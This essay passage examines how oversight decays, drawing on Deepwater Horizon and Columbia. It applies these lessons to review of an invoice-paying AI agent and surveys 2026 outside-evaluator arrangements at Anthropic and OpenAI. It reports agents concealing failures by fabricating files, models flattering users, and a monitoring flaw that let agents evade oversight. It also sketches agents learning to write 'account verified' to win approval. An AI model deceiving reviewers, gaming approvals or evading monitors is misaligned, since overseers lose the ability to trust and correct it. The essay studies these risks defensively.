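On Deepwater Horizon, the crew tested the cement seal at the bottom of the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. The pressure should have stayed low if the seal held, but it rose each time. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect", in which fluid around the pipe was squeezing it, and tried a revised test on a smaller pipe. The pressure there stayed low, so they accepted the result as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. Earlier, when three laboratory tests had found the cement mixture unstable, people had blamed the tests.

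In an office this happens more slowly. Suppose the invoice company raises an alarm when the reviewer catches 12 or fewer of the week's 20 planted errors, and the manager lowers the limit by one after each false alarm:

| Alarm at or below | False alarms at a catch rate of 80% | Chance per week of detecting a fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 catches | 3.2% of weeks | 58% |
| 11 catches | 1.0% | 40% |
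| 10 catches | 0.3% | 24% |
| 9 catches | under 0.1% | 13% |

Lowering the limit once may be sensible, because false alarms use up attention. After three such decisions, the alarm hardly ever sounds. A record of limit changes makes the pattern easy to see, because every change follows an alarm and all go in the same direction. The company can slow this down by requiring the manager to calculate what the new limit would miss, and by having someone who doesn't handle the alarms approve the change.

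### Exceptions that become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" to explain why the space shuttle programme did not react to growing evidence of danger before the Challenger disaster of 1986. As Rae and Alexander summarise the idea, once people have absorbed a warning sign into routine operations, it no longer stands out when it appears again.

Their account of Columbia follows this pattern closely. The original design required the shuttle's external fuel tank to shed no debris, but it shed a lot on the first flight. A large piece of insulating foam came off on at least four missions before Columbia's last. After the first of these, a review discussed how to repair the damage but not the future risk. Later, a review of other debris damage concluded that it was no worse than on previous flights. When the foam caused the largest area of tile damage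 so far, the programme recorded it as an "accepted risk". In 2003 the foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

By then the programme was comparing each flight with earlier flights instead of with the original requirement. The earlier flights were also weak evidence of safety, because four losses of foam without a disaster are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of disaster of up to 53% per loss.

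The invoice company might have a rule that blocks payments when the account numbers don't match. One supplier's invoices always fail this check because they use an old number format, so an employee adds an exception. A year later there are 40 exceptions, and a fraudster can get past the rule by using any of those suppliers' names. Most of the exceptions are probably harmless, and a company that allowed none would pay many suppliers late. An exception is a warning sign when its only justification is that nothing went wrong last time.

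### Data that stop arriving

NASA also had a problem with missing data. Before the shuttle flight that preceded Columbia's last, a report gave a 99% probability that no foam would come off the area in question. The calculation left out several known foam losses. It also counted flights with no recorded foam loss as flights without any, although on many of them nobody had observed or recorded the foam's condition. A later review put the probability of foam loss at about 10%, rather than the 1% implied by the report.

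A dashboard can also show missing data as a good result. If a website update breaks the invoice company's complaint form, complaints fall to zero and the display turns green. If the grader stops receiving traces, it flags nothing. The company can find such gaps by comparing numbers that should match, such as the payments the bank carried out and the payments in the log.

Even sophisticated systems can have gaps of this kind. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring for many of their actions. The article does not report that any agent did so. OpenAI says it has since fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its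 production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

### Reports nobody acts on

Monitoring can also reveal a danger without changing what people do. At a meeting in February 2009, Australian insulation industry representatives told the new programme's staff about deaths in New Zealand during the installation of foil insulation, but the staff did not ask for more information. Two of the programme's four deaths were electrocutions involving foil and metal staples. Even after the first death, briefings for the minister described the danger but recommended keeping foil in the programme.

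Warnings can also weaken as they are passed up to managers. During Columbia's last flight, a team of engineers used a computer model to estimate the damage to the wing. The model predicted dangerous damage, but the engineers believed its estimates were too high and judged the damage acceptable. They weren't confident in this judgement and asked for photographs to settle it, but nobody forwarded the request. The findings that reached the mission's managers left out most of the engineers' uncertainty.

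An invoice company might send a weekly report to 15 people and mention on page four that the reviewer now misses most changes of bank details. If nobody can name a decision that any of the last 50 reports affected, either nothing important has happened or people have stopped reading. The company can tell which by including a serious finding that needs a response, such as a real re-check result, and seeing whether anyone responds.

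### When approvals train the agent

Weak oversight could also affect the agent, through the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. If developers train agents on tired reviewers' approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever is easily approved, which weakens review further. No one has to intend this, because it happens whenever what reviewers approve differs from what is correct.

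Suppose the invoice agent has the wrong account number. The reviewer approves the payment 20% of the time if the agent lists both account numbers, and 80% of the time if it writes "account verified". Training on approvals would then reward writing "account verified" four times as often. The reviewer approves almost all correct payments however the agent describes them, so training on those would do little to offset this.

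Evidence supports parts of this loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models validated users more often than people did in the same situations, and users preferred these models to less flattering ones and trusted them more. They also cite tests in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. Apollo Research's finding about graders is further evidence that training can teach a model to please whoever scores it.

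The complete loop is still conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential", and they present no case in which a deployed agent learned from tired reviewers' approvals and then became harder to check. A researcher could test it by training one copy of a model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones, then having new reviewers look for the same known errors in both copies' proposals.

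Mitchell and colleagues note a shift toward training on feedback from AI systems instead of people. This shift could weaken the loop, because tired reviewers would have less direct influence on training. It could also hide the loop, because an AI grader that had learned from those reviewers' past approvals could pass on their habits.

Most companies that pay invoices don't train their own models, but they can create a small version of the loop by using approved payments as examples in the agent's prompt. They can avoid it by including only payments that someone has re-checked. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that developers use approvals as a training signal only if they audit those approvals against independent measures of oversight quality.

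### Upkeep of the monitoring system

Planting an error in the queue tests the reviewer, but the company can test the whole chain by sending a known fault through it, such as an invoice with a false account number, and tracking what happens. The grader should flag the payment, the flag should reach the log and raise an alarm, and the alarm should reach a particular person who can stop the payment. If each of these five steps works 95% of the time, the whole chain works only 77% of the time. The company should record which step failed, since a missing alarm and an unanswered one need different repairs.

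A heartbeat signal shows when a data feed has stopped working. Each feed sends a short message at regular intervals, perhaps every hour, and if one doesn't arrive, the dashboard turns grey and alerts someone. But a heartbeat shows only that the connection works. If the complaint form broke, the feed would keep reporting zero complaints, so somebody should also submit a test complaint every week.

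Every check needs a named owner with the authority to repair it, a deputy, and an expiry date. After a year, say, the check ends unless its owner renews it, which gives the company a regular chance to drop uninformative checks. The owner should show that the check recently detected a known fault, rather than judge it by how many real problems it has found, because a smoke detector in a building that never burned would fail that standard.

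Finally, the company can keep a log of decisions that monitoring changed. For each alarm or report, someone writes down what the company did and what it would have done without the information. An entry might read "held payments to changed accounts for two days; would otherwise have paid". "No action" is also acceptable if someone gives a reason.

All these forms of upkeep can become routine in turn:

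| Upkeep | How it becomes routine | How to keep it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Known fault through the whole chain | Staff know the date and the fault | Choose the date at random and the fault anew; have someone outside the team run it |
| Heartbeat signal | It shows a working connection, whatever the data | Compare the log with the bank's figures |
| Named owner | The owner signs without looking | Have the deputy run the next test |
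| Expiry date | The owner renews everything on the last day | Require a recently detected fault for renewal |
| Decision log | Every entry reads "no action" | Reopen a few random entries each quarter |
| Outside review | The same reviewers check the same things each year | Let the reviewers choose what to examine and report what they couldn't see |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotations, planted errors and audits remain effective as a reviewer's judgement deteriorates because they don't depend on it. That seems right, but someone else still has to run them carefully. Nobody seems to have tested these measures together in companies that deploy agents.

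Comparing the monitoring with records that don't depend on anyone's attention inside the company, such as the bank's statement or a supplier's accounts, is more useful than adding layers of checking, which the Boeing reviews showed doesn't solve this problem. A few such comparisons, with faults that vary between tests, are probably better than a long list of fixed checks. They also leave people enough time to do each one properly.

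### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside reviewers haven't grown used to a company's exceptions, and their careers don't depend on its good results. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

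Anthropic began embedded evaluation with a commercial partner, Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

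The next dispute was about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators start with less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

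OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary considerably, as three of the arrangements show:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
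| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information; staff's statements only if OpenAI attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to this much control and to the different terms for each evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair for this first phase, though Transluce and OpenAI plan broader access after the pilot, in early 2027.

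Goodfire, by contrast, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find faults during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This may well make the models safer, but it is closer to technical assistance than to an independent check.

Under the information test, a favourable report means more if the evaluators could have found a serious problem and told the public about it. The METR and Redwood pilot met the first condition, because it found vulnerabilities, but only partly met the second. The public received a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under Transluce's terms, a problem in an internal-only model would reach a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. This restriction could cover some of the most important cases, since the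 agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Several of the terms make an uninformative review easier to recognise. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to attest to an employee's statement, and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, is a precedent. METR saw the unredacted report and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them.

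How evaluators are funded and chosen remains a problem. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and that Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot. But the companies still choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may not be invited back. Critics quoted in the article compare this to conflicts of interest in accounting and want governments to regulate instead.

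Evaluators can also have too much to read. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Mother Jones, the researchers had a total of six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Their position was much like that of an invoice reviewer with 2,000 payments a week. The same methods could show how much evaluators miss. For example, a third party could hide records of a few known incidents in the material and count how many the evaluators find.
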